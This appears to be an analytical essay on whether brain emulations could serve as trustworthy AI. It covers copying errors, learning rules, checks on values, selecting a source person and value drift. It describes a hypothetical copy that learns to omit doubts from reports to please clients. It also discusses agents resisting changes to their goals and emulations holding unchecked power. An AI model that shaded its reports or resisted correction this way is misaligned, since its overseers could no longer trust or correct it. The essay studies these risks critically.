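Some values survive very large differences between brains. No two people have the same wiring, yet almost everyone would refuse to leave an injured hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats. When McCormick and colleagues asked about this and seven similarly selfish acts, patients with hippocampal damage rejected every one, and controls approved of only 2.7%. Copying ordinary decency may therefore require less fidelity than copying a particular person's unusual honesty. This helps Chalmers, who wants only broadly human values, but not a team that chose its source person for being better than most people, because that team's copy must preserve whatever makes the person different.

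Brains can also survive major disruption. People have recovered after cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity, so a person's character does not depend on unbroken activity. The amnesic patient known as H.M. lost much of both hippocampi to surgery and could barely form new memories, but researchers who worked with him for decades found him friendly and good-natured. Eth's argument that an emulation would tolerate small mistakes relies on this sort of robustness.

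Eth is probably right about random errors and some local ones. However, the worst errors in an emulation might be systematic. If programmers get the rule for strengthening a synapse slightly wrong, they get it wrong at every synapse that uses the rule, and no healthy tissue remains to compensate. One commenter on *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly suggests that random noise in each neuron's firing might cancel out, whereas subtly false memories could do real harm. The essay itself predicts harmful errors, with whole areas of neural activity missing or distorted. A copy might then feel no dread of things that should frighten it, and such failures could compound.

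### Four copies of one honest person

Suppose a team scans the brain of Ruth, an auditor who has never signed accounts she believed to be false. The team makes four copies and puts each to work at an accounting firm. The first copy cannot form lasting memories. The second learns by a rule that engineers fitted with machine learning because they could not work out the rule Ruth's brain uses. The third has no hormonal signalling, and the fourth is accurate in all these respects. What is known about brains allows some reasonable guesses about how each copy would behave, though nobody can be sure.

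After a minute, all four copies would probably show the same values. If a manager asked each copy to overlook a missing payment, each would refuse. The refusal depends mainly on old memories and fast electrical activity, which they all share.

The copy without lasting memory still refuses at the end of the day, but it has forgotten a promise it made to a client that morning, so it breaks its word without meaning to. The manager has tried twenty excuses on it, and it remembers none of them. If it resembles the patients with hippocampal damage, it may judge some hard cases more rigidly than Ruth would. After a year it still has the values Ruth had on the day of the scan, but it is not very useful. It cannot learn, for instance, that a rule which used to protect investors now helps a fraudster.

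Consider a copy of Ruth that learns by a substitute rule, which engineers trained to make the copy good at its job. After a day, the copy is still honest, as far as anyone can tell. That afternoon it left a small doubt out of a report, and the client was pleased. Ruth would have felt uneasy and corrected the report the next morning, but the substitute rule may simply strengthen whatever wins approval. After a year of learning this way, the copy may leave out serious doubts while still sincerely calling itself honest, or it may be as scrupulous as Ruth. Nobody could tell which from its first day, and its work may be excellent in either case.

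The copy without hormones might show its fault sooner. By evening it has sat through an angry meeting without the surge of stress hormones that Ruth would have had. It knows that fraud is wrong, but finding fraud may trouble it less, a little like the patients who can state moral rules without feeling their force. It might also be braver about reporting what it finds. After a year it may be listless and stop looking for fraud, since people with severe hormone deficiencies often become apathetic or depressed. Doctors treat those people by replacing the hormones, and engineers could try the same. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the body's chemistry to be fairly simple to model compared with the brain, because it involves perhaps 2,500 compounds and mostly changes over seconds or longer.

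After a day, the accurate copy refuses to overlook the payment, for Ruth's reasons. After a year, it may have changed its mind about some things, as Ruth might have in the same job. It might think, for example, that auditors should report their suspicions earlier. Such a change would not be a copying error, even if the copy's employers disliked it.

One way to avoid the slow failures is to run each copy only briefly. A commenter on *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* imagines many snapshots that each behave like a person for a limited time and pass work to one another. The commenter thinks a copy accurate for two weeks could be more reliable than current AI systems at making decisions its source would endorse. The essay's author doubts that copies lasting two minutes, or even thirty, could work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI, because each would have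 too little time to understand the problem or tell good work from bad. The author finds the idea plausible for copies that last five or ten hours and thinks a month would probably be enough. But over a month the copies would need to learn much as their source does, which brings back the problem of the learning rule.

### Filling gaps by machine learning

The engineers in Ruth's case trained a substitute because they lacked data, and real engineers would be tempted to do the same. *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that such substitutes weaken the main reason for trusting an emulation, which is that the copy should be good because it contains the mechanisms of a good person's brain. Each trained substitute replaces one of those mechanisms with a part that works but isn't copied from that brain.

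The essay argues that training favours usefulness over humanness because usefulness is easier to find and to measure. Many learning rules could make an emulation good at accounting, but only a few would make it change over the years as Ruth would. Engineers can score its accounts automatically, but they have no comparable score for how much it resembles Ruth or how morally good it is. Training it to imitate her would not solve the problem, because language models imitate people fairly well without working like them internally. The emulation could therefore become less human as it becomes more capable.

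If this is right, gap-filling brings back the uncertainty that emulation was supposed to remove. Li and colleagues found that language models with the same training in good conduct could still have different values. A fitted learning rule could likewise give a copy different values from Ruth's, even if the copy has her memories and sounds exactly like her. People might trust such a copy more than they would trust an ordinary AI, though they would have less reason to.

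Zanichelli and colleagues favour a more careful kind of fitting. Researchers would record the activity of a small animal's whole brain, map its structure and molecules, and train a model to predict from that map how each part works. They could then apply the model to larger brains, which nobody can record so completely. There is some evidence that this could work, because in one region of the mouse cortex the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. The model is trained to match real neurons rather than to do a job well, so the complaint about usefulness mostly doesn't apply to it.

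The essay replies that the strength of a synapse is only one electrical property, and that researchers would also have to predict how genes and the shapes of cells change over hours and days, which is much harder. This is a good reply, because learning depends heavily on those slow changes, but it doesn't rule out all fitting. If researchers adjust only one number in an equation taken from biology, there is little room for training to produce something inhuman. There is much more if a neural network stands in for the whole learning process. Training on results is a natural approach. According to the essay, researchers fitted one well-known model of part of the fruit fly's brain to behaviour and another to performance on a task.

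Another commenter suggests emulating flies first, then mice, then primates. Researchers could then discover whether a neglected detail matters long before anyone emulated a human. They could also test some simple forms of caring, such as whether an emulated mouse mother still retrieves stray pups. But animals don't make decisions like refusing to sign false accounts, so animal tests could not show that a method preserves the values for which people would choose someone like Ruth.

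### Checking that the values match

The usual scanning method destroys the brain, so nobody could ask Ruth and her copy a new question and compare their answers. The team would have to question her before she died and keep some of her answers secret from the people building the copy. They should also ask her the same questions twice, some months apart, because people are not perfectly consistent. Suppose she answers 200 moral questions and gives the same answer the second time to 180 of them, or 90%. A copy that agreed with her on 176 would match her about as well as she matches herself, since chance could easily move the score by a few percentage points. If it agreed on only 140, the gap would be too large to explain by chance, and something would be wrong.

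Rare failures are harder to find. If the copy behaves honestly in 300 independent tests, the results show with 95% confidence only that it would act dishonestly in fewer than about 1% of similar situations. If it made 1,000 such decisions a day, nearly ten could still be dishonest. The ultimatum game suggests that answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to conduct, so the tests would also need to include real temptations.

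The team should also look beyond the answers. On 37 of the 50 questions that McCormick and colleagues asked, patients with hippocampal damage gave much the same answers as the controls. Yet electrodes on their fingers recorded stronger emotional arousal for every type of question, including those with no moral content. The team could similarly record Ruth's brain and body while she considers a dilemma, then check whether the copy reaches its answer in the same way. The patients' relatives, who had known them for 32 years on average, reported that the patients had become more dependent and more easily overwhelmed. Ruth's family, and others who live or work with the copy for months, might also notice changes that questionnaires don't cover.

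All these checks compare the copy with something Ruth did while she was alive, so they cannot show what she would have done as software with powers she never had. For such situations, the team could compare copies made at different levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building one model at the highest possible resolution and finding out how far simpler ones can depart from it before their behaviour changes. If level 5 and level 7 copies of Ruth responded alike to sudden power, the extra detail would probably not matter in that situation, although both copies might share the same mistake.

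Sandberg and Bostrom also propose that researchers grow an artificial brain inside a computer, produce virtual slices of it, and test whether their methods can rebuild the original from the slices. They suggest this as a check on how well the methods recover the wiring, but it could also test behaviour. Because the original is software, researchers could put both it and the reconstruction into any new situation and see whether they made the same choices. However, the artificial brain would contain only the processes that its designers knew about. If a person's honesty depended on some other process, a method could pass every one of these tests and still produce a dishonest copy.

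## Whose mind to copy, and whether known character predicts conduct in a new situation

A perfect copy of Ruth would be only as trustworthy as Ruth, so a team that could copy anyone would still have to recognise a suitable person (premise 4). Ruth's colleagues know that she is an honest auditor, but the team needs to know what she would do as software, perhaps with far more power than any auditor has had.

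### Ways of knowing someone's character

The most obvious evidence of Ruth's character is her thirty years of honest accounts, which are hard to fake but don't reveal why she was honest. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) note that someone who follows rules to avoid punishment would cheat if they expected to get away with it, whereas someone who cares about fairness would be more reliable. Both have the same record while inspectors are checking the books. Other acts would reveal more but are hard to observe, because few people get the chance to save a life, and people who cheat on their taxes or their spouses try to hide it.

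Psychologists could also give Ruth a questionnaire such as the HEXACO, a widely used personality test that includes a question about stealing a million dollars with no risk of getting caught. People can lie in their answers. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a comparison in which job applicants scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on the test's fairness scale than people who took it for research. If scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant scored higher than about 80% of the research participants. A volunteer who hopes to live on as an emulation has more to gain from a high score than a job applicant does. Other people sincerely overrate themselves. In one study, prisoners rated themselves as kinder and more honest than the average member of the public.

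Questionnaires sometimes predict conduct. In a bribery game run by Tanner, Linder and Sohn (2022) for *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?*, people who considered any compromise of their integrity unacceptable were less willing to take bribes. But in the experiment in *How often do you cheat?*, honest and dishonest participants had similar scores for honesty and humility. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, answers to imaginary moral dilemmas also have a mixed record of predicting real behaviour, partly because many researchers compared a single answer with a single act.

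Friends and colleagues see Ruth from the outside, but they have biases too. Sun and Schwitzgebel describe the ideal informant as someone who knows a person well but doesn't particularly like them. Such informants are scarce because people usually like those they know well. The team should therefore ask several people from different parts of Ruth's life, including some she didn't suggest. Even they may not notice if Ruth is dishonest, because they would have to know the truth to recognise a lie.

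The most useful thing to know about Ruth would be why she acts well. If she refuses to sign false accounts because she thinks of the pensioners who would lose their savings, she would probably still refuse when nobody could punish her. If she mainly fears disgrace, great power could take away her reason to be honest. We could use her reasons to predict how she would act in situations nobody has seen her in, which we could not do from her record or a test score alone. But Ruth may be wrong about her own reasons, and a scan of her brain would probably not reveal them.

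Sun and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone could accurately measure a person's overall goodness, partly because people reasonably disagree about what goodness is. They are more hopeful about measuring narrower qualities, such as honesty at work. Such measurements would help more in choosing people to emulate as trustworthy researchers than in choosing a good person to turn into a superintelligence.

### The situationist challenge

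If we know that Jim is courageous, we expect him to do his duty on a sinking ship, even if we have never seen him on one. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, gives this example and argues that such predictions are much less reliable than people think. He and Gilbert Harman are the best-known philosophical defenders of situationism, the view that differences in behaviour owe more to people's situations than to their characters. Premise 4 requires a similar prediction, about how a person of known character would act when running on a computer.

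According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), Doris and Harman doubt that most people have *global* traits, which hold across very different situations. Ruth would have global honesty if she were truthful with clients, tax inspectors, her husband and strangers on trains. Doris accepts that people have stable habits, but he thinks they typically have only *local* traits, such as honesty when auditing. He also thinks one person's local traits can differ greatly in moral quality, so Ruth might be scrupulous at the office and lie constantly at home.

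Much of the evidence concerns helping strangers. In a 1972 experiment, someone dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth at a shopping centre. The experimenters had left a dime in the coin return for some callers. Of the 16 who found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, but only one of the other 25 did. Doris opens his paper with this result. Later researchers had trouble replicating it, although many other studies have found that a good mood makes people more helpful.

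In a 1969 experiment, participants heard a crash from the next room, followed by a woman's cries of pain. Of those who were alone, 70% did something to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. Victims seem to fare better outside the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analysis of 219 security camera recordings of aggression in public places, in which at least one bystander intervened 91% of the time. But the average incident had about 16 bystanders, and fewer than four of them stepped in. A victim could usually expect help from someone but not from any particular bystander, and a project that copies one person depends on how that particular person acts.

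Being in a hurry can also strongly affect whether people help. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students to give a talk in another building, on a route that took them past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were late. The groups were small, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is large.

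The most disturbing evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give an innocent person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were secretly fake. In one version, 80% of participants continued to at least 270 volts, by which point the victim was screaming and demanding to leave, and 65% went all the way to 450 volts. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the experiment but stopped it after 150 volts to protect the participants. At that point 70% were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, so Milgram's result up to 150 volts has held up fairly well. Philip Zimbardo's simulated prison, another favourite example of situationists, has held up much less well, and some critics want textbooks to drop it.

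Doris can also explain why people seem more consistent than these experiments suggest. Most people meet the same kinds of situation repeatedly, so their behaviour is regular even if their traits are narrow. Ruth has spent thirty years among colleagues who expected honesty and inspectors who checked for it. Her record of honesty may owe a lot to them, and her copy might not have similar colleagues or inspectors. Doris thinks it is often safest to predict that a person will do what most others would do in the same situation. That advice doesn't help with an emulation, because there have been no earlier emulations whose behaviour could guide the prediction.

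### Replies from defenders of character

Some philosophers reply that the experiments were poor tests of character. One objection in *Errors about errors* (Sreenivasan, 2002) is that the experiments ignored how participants understood the situation. A person who hears a scream while a stranger calmly carries on may conclude that nothing is wrong. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver suggest that many participants were confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves, and that people don't realise how powerful this fear is. If they are right, the causes of behaviour lie partly within the person. A team could then look for candidates who are willing to risk embarrassment when it matters.

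Walter Mischel, the psychologist who did most to start the situationist movement, came to describe personality as a pattern of "if–then" responses. He and his colleagues watched children at a summer camp and found that some tended to become aggressive when another child teased them, while others did not. *Understanding moral character through context*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes similar differences in honesty, with structured surroundings making most people more honest but a minority reliably less so.

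This view of character allows some predictions about conduct in new surroundings, because a strange situation can have familiar features. If Ruth becomes defensive whenever someone criticises her, at work or at the bowling alley, she would probably do so as an emulation too. But the team would have to know which features of her new life would matter to her, and some features, such as disagreeing with a hundred copies of herself, resemble nothing in her past.

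Other psychologists defend traits by measuring behaviour many times. William Fleeson treats a trait as the whole spread of a person's behaviour, so a kind person may often be unkind but is kind more often than most people. *Eavesdropping on Character* (Bollich, Doris and colleagues, 2015) tested whether how often a person behaves in a given way stays stable over time. In the study, 186 people wore a device that recorded snippets of sound over one or two weekends, and listeners noted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as apologising, showing sympathy and bragging. For the 73 healthy adults who wore it on two weekends about ten weeks apart, the average correlation between weekends was 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It ranged from 0.84 for apologising to almost zero for gratitude and bragging.

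Moral behaviour was therefore at least as stable as people's use of words such as "the" and "of", which the researchers measured for comparison. But this doesn't refute situationism, because Doris had always accepted that people behave similarly in similar situations. He and the other researchers acknowledge that behaviour may have been stable because people's situations stayed the same. The device also could not detect cheating, and it did not cover rare acts of courage. These findings would justify hiring Ruth for another year as an auditor, but they provide little evidence on whether to give her control of a thousand computers.

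The philosopher Christian Miller takes a position between Doris and the traditional defenders of virtue. He thinks most people have global traits, but that these traits combine good and bad dispositions and are neither virtues nor vices. If he is right, an emulation would also inherit its source person's bad dispositions, including any that ordinary life had never brought out.

Many defenders accept that virtue is rare, as Aristotle did. Doris can agree, because he never claimed that nobody has robust traits, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Lack of Character* points out. A suitable person to copy could therefore exist even if situationism is true, but the few good people are hard to distinguish from the many who look just like them.

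### Life as an emulation

An emulation's life could differ from any a human has led. If it ran at a hundred times human speed, a week without a message from a biological friend would feel like almost two years. It might work alongside many copies with the same memories and the same blind spots. It would not grow old, so age would never make it hand over to someone else. It would see through cameras or live in a simulated body, and might find its own hands unfamiliar. In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin says that lacking a body and friends could disturb its mind, and that it might feel like a prisoner or a slave. It might also have enormous power, with nobody able to stop it.

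Bostrom worried that a person's darker motives might be copied too, or that an emulation might start to behave abnormally in unfamiliar surroundings. Choosing the person carefully could reduce the first risk, but abnormal behaviour is harder to guard against because it might appear in someone who had never shown any sign of it. Both problems could arise soon after the emulation starts running, long before centuries of experience had changed its values.

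Psychologists have studied power more than any of the other changes. A review led by Tyler Sabey of more than 400 studies found that power affects behaviour mainly by changing how people feel. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), power also amplifies whatever traits leaders already have. These findings don't support the simple claim that power corrupts. If emulations respond to power in the same way, choosing the right person matters even more than it does for human leaders, and power could magnify a small fault that the team had missed or decided to tolerate.

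Experiments on cheating are consistent with this. Lamprinakos and his colleagues found in 2024 that power can make people cheat either more or less, depending on which thoughts it gives them confidence in, so someone already thinking of excuses would be a bad person to empower. The review *On power and its corrupting effects* presents more pessimistic evidence, including experiments in which power made people feel entitled and brain imaging which suggests that power makes people less uncomfortable about having more than others. The imaging also suggested that self-interested people in particular had trouble restraining themselves.

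Power may have close to no effect on helpful behaviour on average. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found no significant overall effect of making people feel powerful, although the effect depended on how visible the helpful act was to others. This exception is important for an emulation whose actions nobody can follow. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) examined acts that would not improve a person's standing, and found that extra power encouraged them more than extra status did. Studies of wrongdoing, however, tend to link power with worse behaviour.

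All this evidence concerns mild forms of power. In many experiments, participants remember a time when they were in charge, or decide how to share a little money. Even a chief executive is constrained by a board, rivals and the police. Many people with nearly unchecked power have used it terribly, but most dictators fought hard for their positions. A project could choose someone who had never wanted power, and such a person might handle it better, though nobody has enough evidence to say how much better.

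### A screening example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one candidate in ten would remain trustworthy with great power. The team has a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, both for people who would remain trustworthy and for people who wouldn't. It tests 1,000 candidates. Of the 100 trustworthy ones, 90 pass. Of the 900 others, 90 also pass, because the test is wrong about a tenth of them. A candidate who passes is therefore trustworthy with probability

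90 / (90 + 90) = 50%

A candidate who passes the first test has only a 50% chance of being trustworthy, even though the test sounds very good. The team then gives a second test to everyone who passed. This test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Now 81 trustworthy candidates and only 9 others pass, so the probability that a passing candidate is trustworthy rises to 81 / 90, or 90%.

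The result depends heavily on how common trustworthiness is to begin with:

| Candidates who would be trustworthy | After one test | After two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 90% |
| 8 in 10 | 97% | 99.7% |

The bottom row might describe people who would be trustworthy as ordinary researchers under supervision. The upper rows are closer to what a project would face if it wanted someone to become a superintelligence. This is a strong reason to prefer the modest plan of using emulations as trusted workers.

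In practice, an unsuitable candidate who passes one test might well pass the others too. Suppose the team interviews a candidate's colleagues and then watches the candidate handle money. A man who behaves well because he fears getting caught could pass both tests for that reason. If 60 of the 90 unsuitable candidates who passed the interview test also pass the money test, along with 81 trustworthy ones, the probability that a candidate who passes both is trustworthy is only 81 / 141, or about 57%. Ten more tests of the same kind might raise that probability very little.

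The 90% accuracy figure is also a guess that nobody could check in advance. To measure how well a test picks out people who would be trustworthy as powerful emulations, researchers would need to have seen many people become one. They could check the test against people who gain power in ordinary life, such as new managers or lottery winners, but that is a much smaller change. Testing the running copy directly would provide better evidence, but only after the team had chosen whom to scan.

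### Who would be chosen

Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than the average person. He argues that far more people would want to copy someone better than themselves than someone worse, especially when so much is at stake and the public is debating the choice. He admits that unethical people might have the means to get themselves copied. His argument also assumes that the public has a say, but a government that built the first emulation in secret might choose someone for their loyalty rather than their ethics.

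Volunteers would also be self-selected. The first scans will probably destroy the brain and may well fail, so the people who come forward will tend to be unusually willing to take risks, which is a worrying trait in someone who will soon handle dangerous technology. A project could avoid this bias by recruiting people who are already dying, or by using brains that people arranged to have preserved after death. But a dying volunteer may not have time for years of assessment, and the team can't interview someone who has already died.

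Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, offer the most detailed plan for choosing whom to copy. They draw on the selection of astronauts, judges and medical research volunteers. The team would appeal for applicants worldwide and reject anyone who was younger than 21, was older than 65 or had a history of brain injury. The rest would take psychological tests, made deliberately long and tedious to put off people who weren't serious. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. The plan also excludes people with violent convictions or certain psychiatric diagnoses, as well as the project's own staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

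Feygin and colleagues hope that living together would show the researchers what applicants are really like. Kindness would be harder to fake for a year than on a form. However, the applicants would know that the researchers were watching and that those chosen would gain a kind of immortality, so the visit would show how they behave when they have a strong reason to behave well.

The personality that the plan favours is also open to question. The plan calls for someone friendly, charitable and fairly passive, who dislikes conflict and has little interest in power. Most of this is sensible, but many participants in Milgram's obedience experiments might have fitted the description. People who dislike conflict can find it very hard to tell a scientist that they won't continue. A better candidate might be someone like Ruth, who is kind but has refused a powerful client to his face.

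Turchin suggests choosing a person with extensive training in moral philosophy and AI safety, who might prepare for years and would be comfortable with being copied and restarted often. The AI safety training would be useful, but the philosophy may do less to improve the person's conduct, since Schwitzgebel's earlier research found that professional ethicists behave about as well as other professors. Someone comfortable with being copied and restarted would find life as an emulation more bearable, but might also be unusually indifferent to death. A team would want to know whether that indifference extended to other people's deaths.

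Over time, employers might have more influence than any selection committee over whose minds are copied. Eth describes Hanson's prediction that once emulations cost less than human workers, companies will copy the most profitable ones in huge numbers. Hanson expects them to be smarter, more patient and more focused on work than most people today. He also sees weak evidence that they would be more law-abiding and trustworthy. But companies want workers who are loyal to them, and an emulation that never questions an order might be more profitable than one with a conscience. Eth accepts that this pressure could outweigh people's wish to copy ethical people. Choosing the first person carefully would then matter only if that person's emulation influenced what came next.

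### One person's values or many people's

Even a person of excellent character has views that other good people reject. Ruth might oppose abortion or support it, and she might think animals matter as much as people. These opinions need not affect her work as an auditor, but as a superintelligence she could impose them on everyone. Chalmers asks only for broadly human values, but a project that wanted to copy an unusually good person would need some agreement about who qualifies. Fleeson, Furr and colleagues (2024) worried about such disagreement, so in *Consensus, controversy, and chaos in the attribution of characteristics* they asked participants to choose their own examples of morally exceptional people.

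Copying several people might help. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to emulate a whole team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them goes rogue, and they also want people from different cultures. Some simple arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose that each of three emulations is trustworthy with probability 90%, that their failures are independent, and that any decision needs two votes. The chance that at least two are trustworthy is then

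3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

Three copies of Ruth would not provide this protection, because whatever corrupted one would probably corrupt the others. If something about being an emulation tends to corrupt everyone, emulating three different people would provide less protection than a calculation that treats their chances of corruption as independent would imply.

Experiments on how situations affect behavior give reasons for both hope and worry about such a group. When two authority figures gave Milgram's participants conflicting orders at 150 volts, the participants stopped there or one shock later. Open disagreement among emulations might similarly prevent a disaster. But in another experiment, 70% of people who were alone helped a woman in distress, compared with 7% of those with a passive companion. A group of agreeable people could be worse than one person acting alone, because each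 might take the others' silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Eth makes a bolder claim for diversity. He argues that emulations from different cultures who worked well together would begin to embody coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for the wishes people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky would have the AI follow those wishes. Fast emulations would think faster than people do, and after years in the same project they would have learned a great deal and, in a sense, grown up together.

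The resemblance is only partial, though. Yudkowsky's proposal concerns what everyone would want, but a dozen emulations can report only on themselves. They might come to agree because they understood one another better, or because they had spent years together away from everyone else, like members of an isolated religious community. Another of Yudkowsky's conditions is that people be more like the people they wished to be. Under Eth's plan, the emulations could meet this condition only by changing themselves, and they could make mistakes in doing so. Yudkowsky's proposal also leaves open what to do when informed people still disagree, which may be the most common case.

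Choosing the members would also be a political problem. A group with one person from each country would give Iceland as much influence as India, while a group in proportion to population might contain no Icelander. These questions matter a great deal if the group will govern, and less if the emulations are researchers whose proposals other people can reject. However carefully a project balanced nationalities and religions, every member would be someone willing to have their brain copied, so people whose faith forbids it would have nobody in the group who shared their view.

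## Whether values last through time and self-modification

A team that chose the right person and copied her perfectly would have a trustworthy emulation on its first day. Premise 5 is that the emulation would stay trustworthy. Its values could change through ordinary experience over a possibly very long life, or because someone altered its mind to make it more intelligent. Nobody has altered a mind in that way, but psychologists have learned something about the effects of ordinary experience by questioning the same people years or decades apart.

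### How much people change over a lifetime

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 at the start. Participants rated the importance of nine kinds of value, including benevolence, security and power, seven times between 2008 and 2020. The researchers checked whether people who cared more than others about a value in 2008 still did in 2020. The average correlation was 0.44, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to others.

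Measurement error in the questionnaire probably explains much of the gap between that correlation and 1. Answers given only a year apart correlated at 0.53, and few people can have changed their values that much in a year. If 0.53 is roughly the highest correlation that unchanging values could produce, then another 11 years reduced the correlation to about 83% of its maximum. On this rough estimate, people's values are fairly stable over a decade, but not fixed.

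People varied widely around the average. Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked the nine values at the beginning and the end. The average correlation was 0.61, but a quarter of people scored below 0.47, and at least one person's ranking had almost reversed. The youngest generation changed most and the baby boomers least. Anyone planning to copy one person's values needs to know how stable that person's values are.

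In Germany, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, studied 1,209 peace activists over 18 years and a much larger sample of the general population over 26 years. All the values they measured changed up to about age 40. As people grew older, they tended to care more about safety, tradition and other people's welfare, and less about power and success. This is a reason to choose someone over 40 to emulate, and the direction of change is mostly reassuring. But the evidence is thin, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only these German and Dutch projects as having followed adults long enough to show how their values develop over life.

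*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described their personalities in high school and 50 years later. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation for a trait was 0.31. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve, a teenager who is more conscientious than most has about a 60% chance of being more conscientious than most at 66, compared with 50% if there were no connection. Traits changed by half a standard deviation on average, generally towards greater maturity.

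An even longer study found less stability. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated them at 14. Ratings at 77, made by the participants or their friends, did not correlate significantly with the teachers' ratings, although a more complex analysis found some stability in how steady their moods were. Damian and colleagues point out that the raters changed, which may explain much of the result.

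Both studies began in adolescence, and a team would not copy a teenager. *Personality stability and change*, a meta-analysis of 178,503 people, found that traits become more stable through early life and level off in stability in young adulthood. Someone copied at 50 should therefore keep their character better than these studies suggest.

Still, personality changes more than people expect. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer et al., 2026) combined eight surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average conscientiousness rose by about half a standard deviation, and neuroticism fell by 0.4 standard deviations. These changes were similar to those in self-esteem and life satisfaction. Yet 887 Americans who were asked how much 25 characteristics change over life put personality traits among the most stable. A selection committee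 would probably also overestimate how stable Ruth's personality is, and Ruth might too.

### From decades to centuries

In Salamon's example, emulated researchers live through 400 subjective years at a hundred times human speed. Nobody has studied a mind anywhere near that old, so any prediction depends on how one extrapolates from the existing figures.

Suppose that values keep 83% of their stability for every further 11 years. After a century, the correlation between an emulation's values and those it started with would be about

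0.83^(100/11) ≈ 0.18

After 400 years it would be about 0.001, so the care that went into choosing the source person would have been wasted.

The prospects are better if part of a person's character is permanent, because the correlation would then fall for a while and level off. Earlier modelling suggested that personality correlations starting in adolescence should level off at about 0.20, before correction for measurement error. Damian and colleagues' uncorrected figure after 50 years was 0.23, which fits well. However, *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) examines a model in which 80% of the variation between older adults is permanent and personality should be just as stable over 20 years as over 10. Data from a large American survey did not show this pattern, so the permanent part is probably smaller.

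Whatever keeps humans stable might also work less well for an emulation. Damian and colleagues mention genes, and people's tendency to seek out the same roles and surroundings throughout life. Most of the emulation models that experts favour leave out gene activity. Ruth has stayed honest partly because she keeps choosing employers and friends who value honesty, but an emulation may be unable to choose its surroundings if its owners decide where it works.

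The evidence therefore supports some confidence that a middle-aged source person's values would last a few decades, and almost none that they would last several centuries. This strengthens the case for slow emulations. At djbinder's estimated top speed, the researchers in Salamon's example would live through only 20 subjective years, and psychologists have at least observed people for that long.

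### Gandhi and the pill

An emulation could try to protect its values from change. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagined a robot that wants only to play chess. It would resist anyone who tried to make it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

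In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He applies this only to final goals, which are close to what Chalmers calls basic values. An intelligent agent will readily change its plans and subgoals when it learns something new.

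In Yudkowsky's illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that some would if he took the pill. This reasoning only requires him to care about the people he would kill, not about his own character.

If an emulation of a kind person reasoned like Gandhi, it would try to stay kind. It would be especially careful about altering its own mind, because such a change affects everything it does afterwards. Omohundro makes this point in *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009). A better way of learning would help a system for the rest of its existence, but a slight change in its goals would make it act badly, by its present standards, for just as long.

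Even an ideal agent would sometimes agree to change its goals. Bostrom describes an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it. It might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others inspect its mind to confirm the change. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept money to promote a marketer's products sincerely. An emulation that had to pay for its own hardware could easily become that poor.

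### Why people are not like ideal agents

Gandhi's reasoning works because he knows what the pill does, his goals agree with one another, and he judges the future by what he cares about now. People often fall short in each respect.

The pill in the story comes with an accurate label, but an upgrade to an emulated brain would not, because its makers could copy the brain without understanding how it produces values. Some Parkinson's patients became compulsive gamblers after taking a drug for their movement, and many of them had no idea that it could affect what they wanted. If Ruth took an upgrade to her memory, she might lose some of her concern for strangers without having the chance to refuse that change.

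People's goals also conflict. Ruth values both honesty and loyalty, and she suffers when she has to report a friend. Bostrom observes that people may want to modify some of their final goals to make them more consistent. Ruth could end her suffering by caring less about her friends or less about the truth, and either change would let her pursue the other goal more effectively. We can't predict which she would choose from the argument for goal protection, and her choice might depend on something as temporary as a bad week at work.

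People also do not always judge the future by their present values. When considering a change that would make her content with dull work, Ruth might think mainly about how pleasant life would be afterwards. An agent that reasons this way does not object to losing its goals, as long as it will be satisfied with the new ones. Ruth might also leave the decision to her future self, assuming that self will be wiser.

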